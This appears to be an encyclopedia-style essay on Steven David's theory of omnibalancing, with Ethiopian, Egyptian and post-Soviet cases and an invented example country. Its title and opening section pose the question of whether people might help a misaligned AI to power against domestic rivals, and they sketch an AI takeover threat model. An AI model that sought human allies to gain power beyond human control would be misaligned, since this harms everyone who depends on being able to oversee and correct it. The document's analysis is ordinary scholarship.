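# Omnibalancing: siding with an outside power, or a misaligned AI, against rivals at home

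## How states choose sides, and why internal enemies were left out

Omnibalancing is the theory that insecure rulers choose foreign allies to help them against every threat to their hold on power, including threats from inside the country. The American political scientist Steven David proposed it in 1991. Ethiopia is a standard example. A military committee, the Derg, overthrew the emperor Haile Selassie in 1974 and inherited his close ties with the United States, which had armed the Ethiopian army for some twenty years. Mengistu Haile Mariam, who came to lead the committee, was fighting secessionists in the northern province of Eritrea as well as rivals in the capital. By the end of 1977 he had switched from the United States to the Soviet Union, which had until then armed his hostile neighbour, Somalia.

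When will people help an outsider they neither trust nor admire because its help weakens an opponent at home? Would some people side with an AI system for the same reason, even if they would reject its goals?

An outside power is an actor from beyond a political community whose help could decide a contest within it. One person may help it out of loyalty, because they value its rule or cause for its own sake, while another gives the same help only to defeat a domestic rival and would stop if that rival ceased to matter.

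So far, outside powers have been foreign states or movements based abroad. A misaligned AI would be a new kind. It is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. This can happen because developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, without writing its goals into it line by line, so it may end up pursuing something other than what they had in mind. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. It need not resemble a war, since people could give up much of the power themselves or help an AI seize it. Nobody has yet observed a person helping a misaligned AI to power in order to beat human opponents, so any answer to the second question has to be inferred, and much of the evidence comes from how rulers and factions have dealt with foreign states.

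### Taking sides without a treaty

AI researchers call a system "aligned" when its goals match what people want from it. International relations scholars have used "alignment" for decades longer to mean taking one side in a conflict, with or without a treaty.

Scholars disagree about whether an alliance requires a treaty. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, found more than thirty definitions of "alliance" in the scholarly literature. Glenn Snyder's definition, one of the strict ones, is a formal association of states for using force, or refraining from it, against states outside the group. Michael Barnett and Jack Levy also include informal relationships, as long as the partners expect to coordinate their security policies to some degree. Korolev prefers "alignment" because the word does not require a treaty, and he looks at the military cooperation that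 two states have actually achieved, since a treaty may promise much more than its signatories can deliver. China and Russia, for example, have no mutual-defence treaty, and observers have called their relationship everything from an "axis of convenience" to an "ambivalent embrace". But if their cooperation is deep, China has access to Russian energy and military resources in its rivalry with the United States, whatever the relationship is called.

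Some security commitments are one-sided. Wilkins (2011), in *‘Alignment’, not ‘alliance’*, gives the example of American security guarantees to Taiwan, which makes no comparable promise in return. He concludes that "alignment" is usually a more accurate word than "alliance", and that treaty alliances are one of several forms of alignment.

Korolev also thinks that alignments pass through early, moderate and advanced stages, rest on long-term strategic causes and rarely end overnight. That may be a fair description of China and Russia, but it fits badly with a government that changes patrons in the middle of a civil war. The plain sense of "alignment" is more useful here, and it also covers actors who could never sign a treaty, such as an army faction, an exile movement or a voter who sides with a foreign power.

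### Power, threat and the bandwagon

The best-known explanation of how states choose sides is balance-of-power theory, which Kenneth Waltz put into its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz reasons that because no government above states will rescue one that is attacked, each has to put its own survival first. A state that grows much stronger than the rest could coerce them, whatever it intends today, so the others tend to join the weaker side. They are safer and more appreciated there, provided that the weaker side can muster enough strength to deter an attack. Joining others against the strongest or most threatening state is called balancing. For instance, England, the Dutch Republic and Austria combined against France when it became the strongest state in Europe under Louis XIV.

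The opposite behaviour is bandwagoning, which means joining the stronger or more threatening side. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, gives an example from the same wars. The Austrian emperor had thought the Italians were loyal to the French side, but they went over to Austria after its army defeated the French at Chiari in 1701. They had no great love for either dynasty and wanted to be with the winner.

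If states mostly balance, a conqueror's success creates new enemies, and a great power can lose a distant ally without expecting the others to defect. If they mostly bandwagon, each victory brings the conqueror new allies and makes the next victory easier. Empires would then be quick to build but fragile, because a small defeat could set off a wave of desertions.

Waltz's version does not easily explain the largest alliances of the twentieth century. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, points out that Britain, France and Russia together controlled 27.9% of world industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After Russia left the war and the United States entered, the share of Germany's opponents was 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. In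 both wars, states joined the side that was already stronger. The countries of western Europe also sought American protection in the Cold War, although in 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%.

Stephen Walt's remedy is balance-of-threat theory, which he set out at length in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). States, he argues, ally against whichever state threatens them most, and power is only one part of a threat. He names four factors:

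- **Aggregate power** is a state's total resources, such as its population, its industry and its armed forces.
- **Proximity** matters because a neighbour can do more harm than an equally strong state an ocean away.
- **Offensive capability** is the ability to attack others, as opposed to defending one's own territory.
- **Perceived intentions** are how aggressive other governments believe the state to be.

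On this account, western Europe sided with the United States, the richer superpower, because the Soviet Union was nearer, had a large army on the continent and seemed more likely to attack. Germany was also weaker than the coalitions that fought it, but its conduct had made it look more dangerous.

These explanations rely heavily on the fourth factor, which is the hardest to measure. A historian who already knows which side a government took can usually find evidence that it feared the other one. Walt concedes that a balance of threats would be hard to measure, but answers that a balance of power is too. That is true, but industrial output, at least, can be measured before governments choose sides.

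Walt also redefines bandwagoning as alignment with the source of danger. A government may do this to appease the threatening state and turn the attack elsewhere, or to share in the spoils, as Mussolini did when he declared war on France in 1940, with the French army already collapsing. Schweller objects that the second motive has nothing to do with danger, since Italy saw a chance to gain territory with little fighting and was not giving in to Germany. He also questions Walt's evidence that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning. Walt tests the claim on states in the Middle East and Southwest Asia that all faced a serious external threat, and such a sample will contain few states that joined the stronger side out of greed. This is a good objection. Walt's account of how states respond to foreign threats is well supported, but it does not fully explain why states take sides.

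### The state as a single actor

Schweller and Walt disagree about motives, but both treat a state such as Italy or France as the actor, and so does Waltz. Scholars call this the unitary-state assumption, meaning that the state acts as one unit, with one list of dangers and one decision about how to meet them. In these theories, the dangers come from abroad. The theorists know that countries contain parties, generals and rebels, but they leave them out partly for simplicity and partly because a government can normally enforce the law inside a country, whereas nobody does this between countries. They therefore treat the struggle for survival as a feature of foreign affairs.

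The simplification loses little accuracy when a government is secure. A Danish prime minister who loses an election can retire or go into opposition. The next prime minister faces the same neighbours with the same armies, and will probably want the same allies. The threats to the country and to its leader may differ slightly, but no rational leader in that position would give up territory to stay in office for another year.

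Suppose a neighbouring state wants one of a country's border provinces, and a group of generals wants to overthrow its president. If the generals succeed, the president can expect prison or a firing squad. The neighbour offers to supply a loyal guard regiment and the names of the plotters if the president stops defending the province. This is a terrible bargain for the country, but it may be the best one available to the president. By balance-of-threat theory, the neighbour is the main danger because it is close, armed and openly aggressive, so the country would be expected to look for allies against it. The president, however, sees the generals as the greater threat.

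Such presidents are not rare. David counted at least 183 successful coups and 174 failed ones in what was then called the Third World between 1945 and the middle of 1985, and he considered these numbers conservative. Foreign governments played a significant part in backing at least 24 of these attempts, and in efforts to put down 14. Together these make up only about a tenth of the total, so most plotters acted without a foreign sponsor. But a foreign sponsor could still help a ruler survive a coup attempt.

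Even Walt's own cases have this domestic side. In 1946 Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the war, and separatist governments held Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. Walt treats Iran's response as balancing against a threatening neighbour, and notes that it had very little American encouragement. In his footnotes he also describes a struggle in Tehran. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, took three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet in August, while founding his own party to run against the Tudeh. In October the Shah ordered him to dismiss the three ministers, and Washington announced only afterwards that it would sell Iran arms. Some years later the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opposed Iran's entry into the Baghdad Pact, a defence treaty with Britain and several of Iran's neighbours, because he thought membership would weaken the Shah at home.

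This does little to weaken Walt's reading of Iran in 1946. The Tudeh leaned towards Moscow, so the Shah's domestic rivals and the country's most dangerous neighbour were on the same side, and a policy against one was also a policy against the other. The unitary-state assumption gives the right answer whenever a ruler's domestic and foreign enemies are on the same side, but it goes wrong when they are not and the ruler has to choose which of them to appease.

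Walt's defenders have another reply, which Schweller finds persuasive. Waltz includes political stability among the elements of a state's power, and Walt includes political cohesion. A country with a hated government and a mutinous army therefore counts as a weak state, and both theorists already expect weak states to bandwagon more often than strong ones. On this view the theory does account for internal enemies, but only as something that reduces the country's strength. Weakness might explain why a government gives in to the nearest great power, but not why it would pass over that power for a more distant one or turn to the patron of its own enemies. Those choices depend on who is trying to overthrow the government and who can help to stop them.

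Some theorists still explain alignment without domestic politics. According to a review at E-International Relations, Motin's account of why minor powers bandwagon with a potential hegemon, such as China or Russia, uses only three causes: the great power's offensive capabilities, support from another great power, and an existing conflict with a third rival. The last cause comes close to David's idea because it allows a government to join a dangerous power out of enmity towards a rival, but that rival must be another state.

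## How omnibalancing works

David drops the requirement that the rival be another state. In a *World Politics* article and the book *Choosing Sides*, both from 1991, he argued that many rulers look abroad for help against anyone who might remove them from office, whether a foreign army, a rebel movement or the commander of the palace guard.

He meant this as a repair to balance-of-power theory, a term he used for Walt's version as well as Waltz's. He kept many of its assumptions. No authority above states can protect them from one another. The people who make foreign policy pursue their own interests, survival above all, and both they and their enemies can always resort to force. They are rational only in the sense that they compare their options and choose the one that seems to serve them best. A ruler who sides with Moscow or Washington for these reasons need not care about communism or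 democracy.

David replaces the state with its leader, so that "survival" means staying in power, and he treats enemies inside the country the same way as foreign ones. For Waltz, politics among states is dangerous because nobody can enforce the rules. David thinks that many rulers face much the same problem at home, since a president whose army will not obey has no higher authority to turn to. Some scholars of Africa had already argued that there was more order between African states than inside them.

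Each change has little effect without the other. If internal enemies count but the state is still the actor, a plot among the officers is only a weakness of the state, which is roughly how Walt's defenders treat it. If the leader is the actor but only foreign enemies count, leader and country will usually want the same thing, because both want to keep invaders out. With both changes, the plotters count as the leader's enemies, and the leader might reasonably make a deal with a hostile government to defeat them.

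### Insecure rulers

David limited his theory to the Third World, which he defined as every country except the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, China and the states of Europe. This definition includes Israel and Singapore but not Albania, so the label itself cannot explain much. As Miller (2002) reports in *Sources of Inter-State Alignments*, the theory depends on two conditions, that leaders are weak and illegitimate and that the stakes of domestic politics are very high.

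A government is legitimate when people accept its right to rule, including people who would prefer a different government. A legitimate prime minister can become very unpopular without fearing a coup, because opponents expect a chance to win power in an election. Where few people accept the government's right to rule, anyone with enough soldiers has about as good a claim to power as the current ruler.

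Legitimacy was scarce partly because many of these states were new. Ayoob (1991), in *The Security Problematic of the Third World*, contrasts them with European states, which had about three centuries after 1648 to consolidate, while their inhabitants came to identify with them. Even so, only about twenty-five of the European states survived as modern states by 1900. Most countries in Africa and much of Asia became independent after 1945, often inside borders that colonial governments had drawn, and many of their citizens felt more loyalty to a region, a religion or an ethnic group than to the state. But the newness of states can't fully explain weak legitimacy, because David notes that it was just as common in Latin America, where most states had been independent since the early nineteenth century.

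Richard Harknett and Jeffrey VanDenBerg, political scientists who later refined the theory, expect more internal threats where the state holds most of a society's wealth. A ruler who loses office there also loses an income, as do the ruler's relatives and supporters, who may have no comparable jobs to go to. They may also face prison, exile or death. They will fight hard to stay in power, and their opponents have an equally strong reason to replace them.

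Foreign conquest, meanwhile, seemed fairly unlikely. According to the essay *Balance of Power in the Third World*, David thought that international norms such as the inviolability of borders protected even weak states from foreign domination. The protection was imperfect. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, although the emir later regained the country. If the state will probably outlive its ruler, the ruler can worry less about it. Ayoob cites a study of Southeast Asia, which he co-edited, in which most leaderships worried mainly about internal threats to their states and regimes.

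### What a count of coups can establish

David's numerical evidence is a count of 357 coup attempts between 1945 and the middle of 1985, about nine a year, of which slightly more than half succeeded. If there were on average about ninety Third World countries in those years, which is a rough guess, each had an attempt about once a decade. Coups cluster, so some rulers were in much more danger than this and others in much less. But a president who hoped to stay for twenty years generally had good reason to watch the army.

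The recorded success rate is probably too high, because a successful coup is hard to miss, whereas a plot that the police break up the night before may leave no public record. Governments also sometimes invent plots when they want to arrest someone, which pushes the rate down.

His figures on foreign involvement are harder to interpret. By his count, foreign governments played a significant part in supporting about 7% of the attempts and in efforts to suppress about 4%. The real numbers are likely to be larger, because sponsors of coups usually hide their role. Even so, the second figure seems to fit the theory poorly. If rulers choose patrons to protect them from coups, one might expect patrons to help suppress more of them. A defender of David can answer that most of the protection comes earlier. A patron that trains the presidential guard, pays the army's wages or passes on the names of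 conspirators may prevent a coup from starting. This is plausible, but the figures cannot confirm it, because nobody can count the coups that were prevented.

More importantly, these figures show that rulers had reason to fear their own soldiers, but not that this fear decided their alliances. Testing that would require comparing the partners that frightened rulers chose with those that secure rulers chose. A matching count of rulers whom foreign armies removed would also help. Miller is probably right that internal conflict has been more common than invasion in many regions, but an invasion can still be a ruler's biggest worry in a particular year.

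Waltz could accept all of this without much difficulty. As Miller points out, Waltz says his theory explains international outcomes, not the foreign policies of particular states, and the largest outcomes depend on the largest states. On this view it hardly matters why a president of Sudan, one of David's cases, prefers one superpower to another. Ayoob partly agrees. He thinks Third World states counted for little in the central strategic balance, and he sees the superpowers' constant competition in the Third World as a sign of this. Nuclear weapons had frozen the rivalry in Europe, so the superpowers pursued it in places that mattered less to them.

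David disagrees, and ends his article by arguing that the Third World is central to international relations. The developed countries had stopped fighting one another, so wars were now fought in the Third World. Some Third World governments had acquired chemical weapons and ballistic missiles, and others were interested in nuclear weapons. The industrial countries also needed Third World oil. David cites research suggesting that politically vulnerable leaders are more inclined to push a crisis to the brink of war. Ayoob adds that most of the world's states were now new ones, and that many of these had no alliance commitments and were "up for grabs".

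These are good reasons. The United States had sent about half a million troops to the Persian Gulf by the month David's article appeared. In any case, the objection is about how much the theory matters, and a theory of how weak rulers choose partners could be true even if no great power cared about those rulers. Anyone who wants to know when people accept an outsider's help against domestic rivals can learn as much from Sudan as from France.

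### The ruler's calculation

David's central claim, as Miller quotes it, is that Third World leaders side with whichever outside power is "most likely to do whatever necessary to keep them in power". The reasoning has several steps, though a ruler might go through all of them in one conversation.

The ruler starts by listing everyone who could end his or her rule. The list might include a general, a secessionist movement, a hostile neighbour and a superpower. David means violent threats, such as coups, revolutions, insurgencies and foreign attack.

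The ruler then ranks the threats by how dangerous they are to the ruler rather than to the country. A neighbour that wants a strip of desert may be a serious threat to the country but hardly any threat to its president. *Balance of Power in the Third World* uses this distinction to criticise David. It argues that secessionists do not threaten the leader at all, because they want to take land away from the state and do not much care who governs the rest. But a leader who loses a large piece of the country often loses office as well. David cites Pakistan in 1971 as a case where leaders had to prevent a secession to stay in power. The military ruler, Yahya Khan, was fighting a secessionist movement in East Pakistan that had India's support. He failed, East Pakistan became Bangladesh, and he resigned within days of his army's surrender there.

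After ranking the threats, the ruler looks for the outside power that can do most about the top ones. David argues that most Third World countries could not build a stronger army on their own, because they could not make the necessary equipment and had to get it from abroad. The ruler may also be afraid of a stronger army. A foreign patron can provide things that the army does not control, such as bodyguards, intelligence and cash.

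The best patron is one that will do "whatever necessary" to keep the ruler in office, and that is not always the strongest one. A great power that would defend the border but insists on fair elections may be less useful than a weaker one that will supply the secret police without conditions. The patron must be both able and willing to help, and willingness may be harder to find.

The power that can help a ruler most may itself be an enemy. David argues that the ruler will then appease this secondary threat, which is real but less urgent, in order to concentrate on the primary one. Treisman (2004) argues that a state with limited resources and many potential enemies may deter the others better if it appeases one of them, because it then has fewer enemies to spread its resources across. This runs against the usual objection that giving in to one challenger encourages the rest. David's rulers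 follow the same logic as Treisman's states, except that some of their challengers are domestic.

A ruler can appease a secondary enemy without changing sides. In the 1960s Iran kept its close ties with the United States while pursuing a limited détente with the Soviet Union and making arms deals with it. Türk, in a study of Iran under the Pahlavi shahs, calls this hedging. A ruler will presumably concede only what is needed to make the secondary enemy stop, which is sometimes much less than an alliance.

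Finally, the patron wants something in return, such as a military base, a share of the mines, votes at the United Nations or a piece of territory. The country bears most of the burden, while the ruler gets most of the protection. David accepts that leaders will sometimes put their own safety ahead of the country's security and its people's welfare. They may know that the bargain is bad for the country, and they need not be unusually wicked to accept it, because a president who expects to be executed if overthrown is likely to give less weight to the country's long-term interests.

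### A president with four enemies

Suppose President Daru governs an invented country, Sarra, and has two enemies abroad and two at home. Kelm, a neighbour with twice as many tanks, claims a fertile valley in Sarra. Borea, a hostile great power on another continent, sends weapons to rebels in Sarra's southern mountains. The rebels want to take the capital. A group of army officers, who have no connection with Borea, want to take it before the rebels do.

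Daru can turn to Aldia or Borea for help. Aldia, a great power and Borea's main competitor, offers tanks and air defences against Kelm but will not get involved in Sarra's internal conflicts. Borea will not help against Kelm, but it offers to stop arming the rebels and to send bodyguards and intelligence officers. In return, it wants a naval base and an end to Sarra's ties with Aldia.

The numbers below are invented too. They are the chances, in per cent, of various events within the next year.

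| | No ally | Aldia | Borea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelm invades and removes Daru | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Borea removes Daru by its own action | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The rebels remove Daru | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| The officers remove Daru | 20 | 18 | 8 |
| **Daru loses office** | **37** | **32** | **17** |
| Kelm seizes the valley, whoever governs | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The total for Daru is the sum of the four rows above it, since only one enemy can remove him first.

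Under balance-of-threat theory, Sarra should side with Aldia. Kelm is close, well armed and openly aggressive, while Borea is far away and supports a rebellion that does not endanger Sarra's borders. Allying with Aldia cuts Sarra's chance of losing the valley from 30% to 5%, far more than any other choice would.

By David's theory, Daru should side with Borea. Kelm is the greatest threat to Sarra but only the third greatest to Daru himself, and Aldia's tanks are almost useless against the two greater ones. Borea's help roughly halves his chance of losing office. It also makes the valley slightly more likely to fall than if Sarra had no ally, but Daru accepts this because he would rather lose the valley than lose office and go into exile.

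Daru can side with Borea without liking it, and the deal would not last if his domestic enemies disappeared. Suppose he makes peace with the rebels and retires the officers, so that each group has only a 1% chance of removing him, whichever partner he picks. His risk is then 4% with Aldia and 7% with Borea, so he should go back to Aldia. David's theory and Walt's lead to the same choice of ally when internal threats are small enough, as in Denmark.

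The example leaves out a lot. Daru's estimates would be guesses, and frightened people often guess badly. He might also wonder whether Borea's bodyguards would still protect him after he quarrelled with Borea.

### When the rebels have a foreign sponsor

Because Borea armed the rebels, it may have been the main threat, with the rebels as its instrument. Daru would then have bandwagoned with the most dangerous foreign state, which Walt's theory can describe without David's. *Balance of Power in the Third World* makes this argument about Mengistu, suggesting that the Soviet Union may have been his principal threat because it had supported both his Somali and Eritrean enemies. It also quotes a later book in which Ayoob describes internal and external factors in many such conflicts as symbiotic, so that neither can thrive without the other.

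David answers by looking at whom the ruler is resisting. A ruler who bandwagons gives in to the enemy he fears most, but Mengistu never tried to appease his primary threats. He appeased their patron to defeat them. Miller therefore thinks this was bandwagoning only on the surface, and that the label misdescribes the motive.

David found no significant foreign role in about nine out of ten coup attempts, which supports his argument a little, though much less for insurgencies. A coup may need only a few hundred soldiers and a single night, but rebels who fight for years need weapons and preferably a border to retreat across, and a hostile neighbour can supply both.

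A more useful question would be what would happen if the sponsor withdrew. If the rebels would collapse, the sponsor is the real threat, and David and Walt are describing the same decision in different words. If the rebels would fight on, or the ruler has other enemies at home whom the sponsor never supported, the internal threat doesn't depend on the sponsor. Daru faces this second kind of threat. If Borea had never armed the rebels and could do nothing about them, their chance of removing him would stay at 12% in every column. His total risk with Borea would rise to 25%, still below the 32% he could get with Aldia, because of what Borea can do about the officers.

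Ayoob comes close to reversing the objection in a 1991 article. He argues that foreign threats often become serious only because of conflicts inside these countries, which spill over into neighbours with similar troubles. Foreign governments can make a rebellion much more dangerous, but they usually need an existing quarrel to exploit. India supported the Bengalis in 1971, but they already had grievances against the government of Pakistan.

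The objection holds in some cases, possibly including Ethiopia. It makes David's theory harder to apply, because someone has to work out how much of each rebellion is home-grown. It does not refute the theory, since many rulers have enemies at home with little or no foreign support.

### A threat for every occasion

The more serious problem is that insecure rulers nearly always have several enemies, so a historian who picks the primary threat after seeing the ruler's choice can make David's theory fit anything. The theory then does not really explain the choice. If Daru sides with Borea, the historian can conclude that he was most worried about the officers, and if he sides with Aldia, that he was most worried about Kelm. If he stays neutral, perhaps he was about equally worried about everyone. Walt's theory has a milder version of this problem with perceived intentions. David's is worse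 because it adds more enemies and the ranking takes place inside the ruler's head.

David has some protection against this. The theory applies only where leaders are weak and the stakes are high. Within those limits, it would be wrong if a ruler facing a dangerous rebellion chose a patron with neither the means nor the wish to help against it, or if a ruler gave in to the most dangerous enemy in order to resist a lesser one. David also says the theory would become irrelevant if internal threats were virtually eliminated as a factor in these leaders' alignments. These are real restrictions as long as researchers judge the conditions without looking at the alliances. Miller, who applies David's ideas to the former Soviet Union, leaves out the Baltic states because they had made successful transitions to democracy and a market economy. That seems fair, since researchers can check this without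 knowing anything about those states' foreign policy.

Later scholars have tended to loosen the theory's restrictions. Harknett and VanDenBerg argue that leaders may appease their internal enemies as well as resist them. This is realistic. Miller finds that post-Soviet leaders who faced relatively free elections struck bargains with powerful domestic groups, while more authoritarian ones preferred repression. But the change means that the theory no longer rules out appeasing internal enemies, one of the few kinds of behaviour it originally excluded. Miller also widens the idea of an internal threat beyond political violence to include other dangers to a leader's career, which almost every politician faces. Türk concludes that balance-of-threat theory explains Iran's foreign policy much better when combined with omnibalancing and hedging, though adding two concepts to a theory will seldom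 make it explain less.

Even in statistical work, a failed prediction may not count against the theory. Nakamura (2011), in *Who Protects Me from Whom?*, examined Third World leaders from 1945 to 2001 and expected both political and revolutionary threats at home to make them more likely to form alliances. Revolutionary threats did, but political threats made alliances less likely. Nakamura, crediting Ayoob, explains this by suggesting that leaders deliberately let tension at home grow until civil war looks possible, because this brings in more military aid, and concludes that the study supports David.

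Some leaders may have behaved like this, but allowing that explanation means either result would have counted in the theory's favour. Nakamura also classes coups as revolutionary threats when introducing the categories but as political threats when interpreting the results. This inconsistency matters because coups are so important to the theory.

This is the only one of the three objections that holds up, but a researcher can avoid it by committing to a ranking of the threats before looking at the alliance. Ayoob sensibly counts a debt crisis or even a famine as a security threat only if it becomes acute enough to endanger a state's borders, its institutions or its government's survival. Miller also partly specifies the predictions. He expects leaders with serious internal threats and heavy economic dependence on Russia to be strongly pro-Russian, leaders with only one of these to be moderately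 so, and leaders with neither to go their own way.

For Sarra, this would mean recording how much territory the rebels hold, how many coup attempts there have been in the past few years, and what each great power has offered to do about these threats, then naming the expected ally. All the evidence would have to come from documents written before Daru decided. This is difficult because rulers rarely write down which of their own generals they fear.

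## Ethiopia, Egypt and later tests of the theory

Dates can make up for some of the missing documents. A ruler who changed patrons before an invasion was not reacting to it, although he may have seen it coming. David tested his theory on two rulers who changed sides in the Cold War, Mengistu in Ethiopia and Anwar Sadat in Egypt. Each switch has an obvious rival explanation that doesn't involve domestic enemies. Mengistu may have needed help against the Somali invasion of 1977, and Sadat may have wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967.

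### Ethiopia changes patrons

By the summer of 1976 the Derg was losing the war in Eritrea. According to Remnek's *Soviet Policy in the Horn of Africa* (1980), Eritrean guerrillas easily routed a peasant militia of 40,000 that summer, and by the following spring they held almost all of the province except its main towns. The defeats were demoralising the army, which the Derg relied on to stay in power. Sudan was helping the Eritreans and other opponents of the regime. In Addis Ababa, the capital, a Marxist party that wanted civilian rule was assassinating the Derg's supporters, and members of the Derg were killing one another.

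The Soviet Union signed its first arms agreement with the Derg in December 1976, for about $100 million of second-line equipment such as T-34 tanks from the Second World War. Around the same time, the outgoing Ford administration cancelled its programme of military grants. In February 1977 Mengistu emerged from a failed coup as the dominant figure in the Derg, and a few weeks later the new Carter administration announced that it had suspended military aid because of human rights violations. In April the Derg expelled the American military advisers and closed the American communications station at Kagnew. Mengistu went to Moscow in May and got about $500 million of more modern weapons. Somalia did not invade the Ogaden, a region of eastern Ethiopia whose people are mostly Somali, until July.

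So the invasion did not start the realignment. Remnek notes that when the Derg made its first agreements with Moscow, the immediate danger lay in Eritrea and along the Sudanese border, and that the Ogaden guerrillas did not become active until early 1977. An observer who looked only at the two states and their patrons would have expected a different outcome. In *Buried in the Sands of the Ogaden*, the American army officer Sam Wilkins (2019) quotes CIA analysts who judged in 1976 that in a war the Soviets would have little choice but to back Somalia, while Ethiopia would almost certainly ask Washington for more help.

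A defender of Walt can reply that the Derg saw the invasion coming. Somalia had supported rebellions in the Ogaden since its independence in 1960 and had a large army with Soviet equipment. By May 1977, according to Wilkins, guerrillas trained and armed by Somalia controlled most of the lowland Ogaden. Becoming a customer of Somalia's supplier was one way to restrain Somalia, and this was probably part of the motive for the May agreement. Ethiopian officials later disclosed that Moscow had assured them in April that there would be no attack. But Soviet officials were also advising the Derg to concentrate on Eritrea, and the Derg was replacing American weapons with Soviet ones even though the change left its army less able to fight at the time. A government that mainly feared Somalia would have had good reason to postpone the change.

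It is less clear how much of a choice the Derg had. Washington had cut off the weapons before the Derg threw the Americans out, so the case does not show that Mengistu preferred the Soviet Union to an equally willing United States. He had little attachment to Moscow, though. In August 1977, with the Somalis advancing, Ethiopia was trying rather desperately to renew its military ties with Washington. David reports that analysts of very different political views agree that the Derg acted to stay in power, not out of ideology. When Soviet support shrank in the late 1980s, Mengistu retreated from Marxism-Leninism and restored military ties with Israel. This looks like siding out of rivalry, since his commitment to Moscow lasted about as long as its help against his enemies.

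Somalia's invasion does explain why the realignment went so far. Around the end of August, Moscow promised Ethiopia another $385 million of weapons. Deliveries were slow at first because the Soviets were still sending some arms to Somalia and wanted to keep their naval facilities there, at Berbera. Mengistu complained at a press conference in September that socialist countries arming Somalia were violating their principles, and by mid-October the Soviet ambassador had announced that those shipments had stopped. Somalia expelled its Soviet advisers on 13 November. A huge airlift to Ethiopia began later that month, about 16,000 Cuban combat troops started to arrive in December, and by March 1978 the Somali army was leaving the Ogaden.

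Remnek points out that the Ethiopians had stabilised their lines outside Harar by late September, so the largest Soviet aid arrived after the worst of the danger had passed. The Soviet Union sent it largely because it no longer had a relationship with Somalia to protect. So even when a ruler chooses a patron in order to survive, the amount of help depends on the patron's own interests.

The dates also bear on the objection that Mengistu was giving in to the Soviet Union because it sponsored his enemies. The objection fits Somalia fairly well, since Somalia depended on Soviet arms. It fits Eritrea badly, because the rebellion there had begun in the early 1960s and its main sponsors by 1977 were Sudan and several other Arab governments. The Eritreans would have fought on without Soviet support, and they kept fighting after the Soviet Union sided with Mengistu.

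David's theory therefore explains the start of the Ethiopian realignment better than Walt's does, and the invasion explains much of its eventual scale. David's theory fits less well in one respect, because Mengistu did not yet control the committee when it signed the December agreement. "The leader" at that point was a group of officers who did not trust one another, though they shared a fear of losing power.

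Soviet help kept Mengistu in office but did not end the rebellions against him. The Soviet Union had sent more than $2.3 billion of equipment by 1983. The Derg had offered the Eritreans a nine-point plan for autonomy, but Remnek thinks the new weapons may have encouraged Mengistu to seek a military victory instead. In May 1991, after Soviet aid had dried up, Eritrean and Tigrayan rebels defeated his army and he fled to Zimbabwe.

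### Sadat's turn to Washington

Sadat became president of Egypt in 1970, when the Soviet Union was arming the country and had thousands of military advisers there. In May 1971 he arrested a group of senior officials for plotting against him. They included Ali Sabri, until recently a vice-president, whom many observers regarded as Moscow's favourite. Sadat nevertheless signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union later that month, because he needed its weapons. In July 1972 he sent most of the advisers home. Egypt fought Israel with Soviet weapons in October 1973, but afterwards he dealt mainly with the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger. He cancelled the Soviet treaty in March 1976, flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and signed a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979. Israel left the last occupied part of Sinai under that treaty in April 1982.

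This was a strange choice for a state that was balancing against its most threatening neighbour, Israel, whose main arms supplier was the United States. David argues that Sadat appeased his foreign enemies to deal with more dangerous ones at home. These included supporters of the previous president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, left-wing students, and Islamists, some of whom attacked a military academy in 1974 as the first step in a planned coup. Poverty made all of them more dangerous. In January 1977 the government cut subsidies on bread and other basic goods, and crowds rioted in cities across the country. About eighty people died before Sadat sent in the army and restored the subsidies. The Soviet Union could provide tanks but not much wheat or credit, whereas American economic aid had reached roughly a billion dollars a year by the late 1970s.

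The simpler rival explanation is that Sadat wanted Sinai back and only the United States could persuade Israel to return it. He often said that the Americans held 99 per cent of the cards.

This fits the early dates better. Sadat sent the Soviet advisers away more than four years before the bread riots, and he could not count on any American money at the time. By January 1977 he had already cancelled the treaty with Moscow. The riots may have hurried him to Jerusalem ten months later, but they cannot explain why he had first turned to Washington. After the peace treaty, the Arab League suspended Egypt's membership and Arab governments cut off their aid. The treaty also made him new enemies at home, and in October 1981 Islamist soldiers shot him dead at a military parade. A president who put domestic enemies first would perhaps have taken the American money and stopped short of a separate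 peace, although Sadat may have misjudged the danger.

David's explanation works better for the years after 1982. Egypt had recovered Sinai by then, but Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept Egypt aligned with the United States for nearly three more decades, and American aid did a lot to keep the army content. Michael Barnett and Jack Levy, in a 1991 study of Egypt from 1962 to 1973, also stress resources. Foreign allies could provide resources that an Egyptian president would otherwise have had to take from his own people, at some risk to himself.

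The two explanations are also hard to separate, because losing Sinai was a domestic problem as well. Sadat had promised that 1971 would be the "year of decision" in the conflict with Israel, and when nothing happened, students occupied Cairo University in January 1972. A president who never recovered the territory might not have lasted. Both theories predict the same choice of partner, so Egypt is a much weaker test than Ethiopia. Sinai probably explains why Sadat turned to Washington, and regime survival helps to explain why the arrangement lasted after the dispute over Sinai was settled.

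### Ukraine and Uzbekistan after the Soviet collapse

In both of David's cases, two superpowers were competing for clients. After 1991, many of the new governments in Central Asia and eastern Europe could find only one patron, Russia, which was also the strongest state nearby. Some Russian politicians talked openly about recovering the lost empire. Balance-of-threat theory implies that the former Soviet republics would resist Russia where they could, and that the strong ones could do so most easily. Miller begins by observing that nearly the opposite happened. The small Baltic states were the most hostile to Russia, while Ukraine, with the largest population after Russia's, moved from an anti-Russian policy to a friendly one and gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory.

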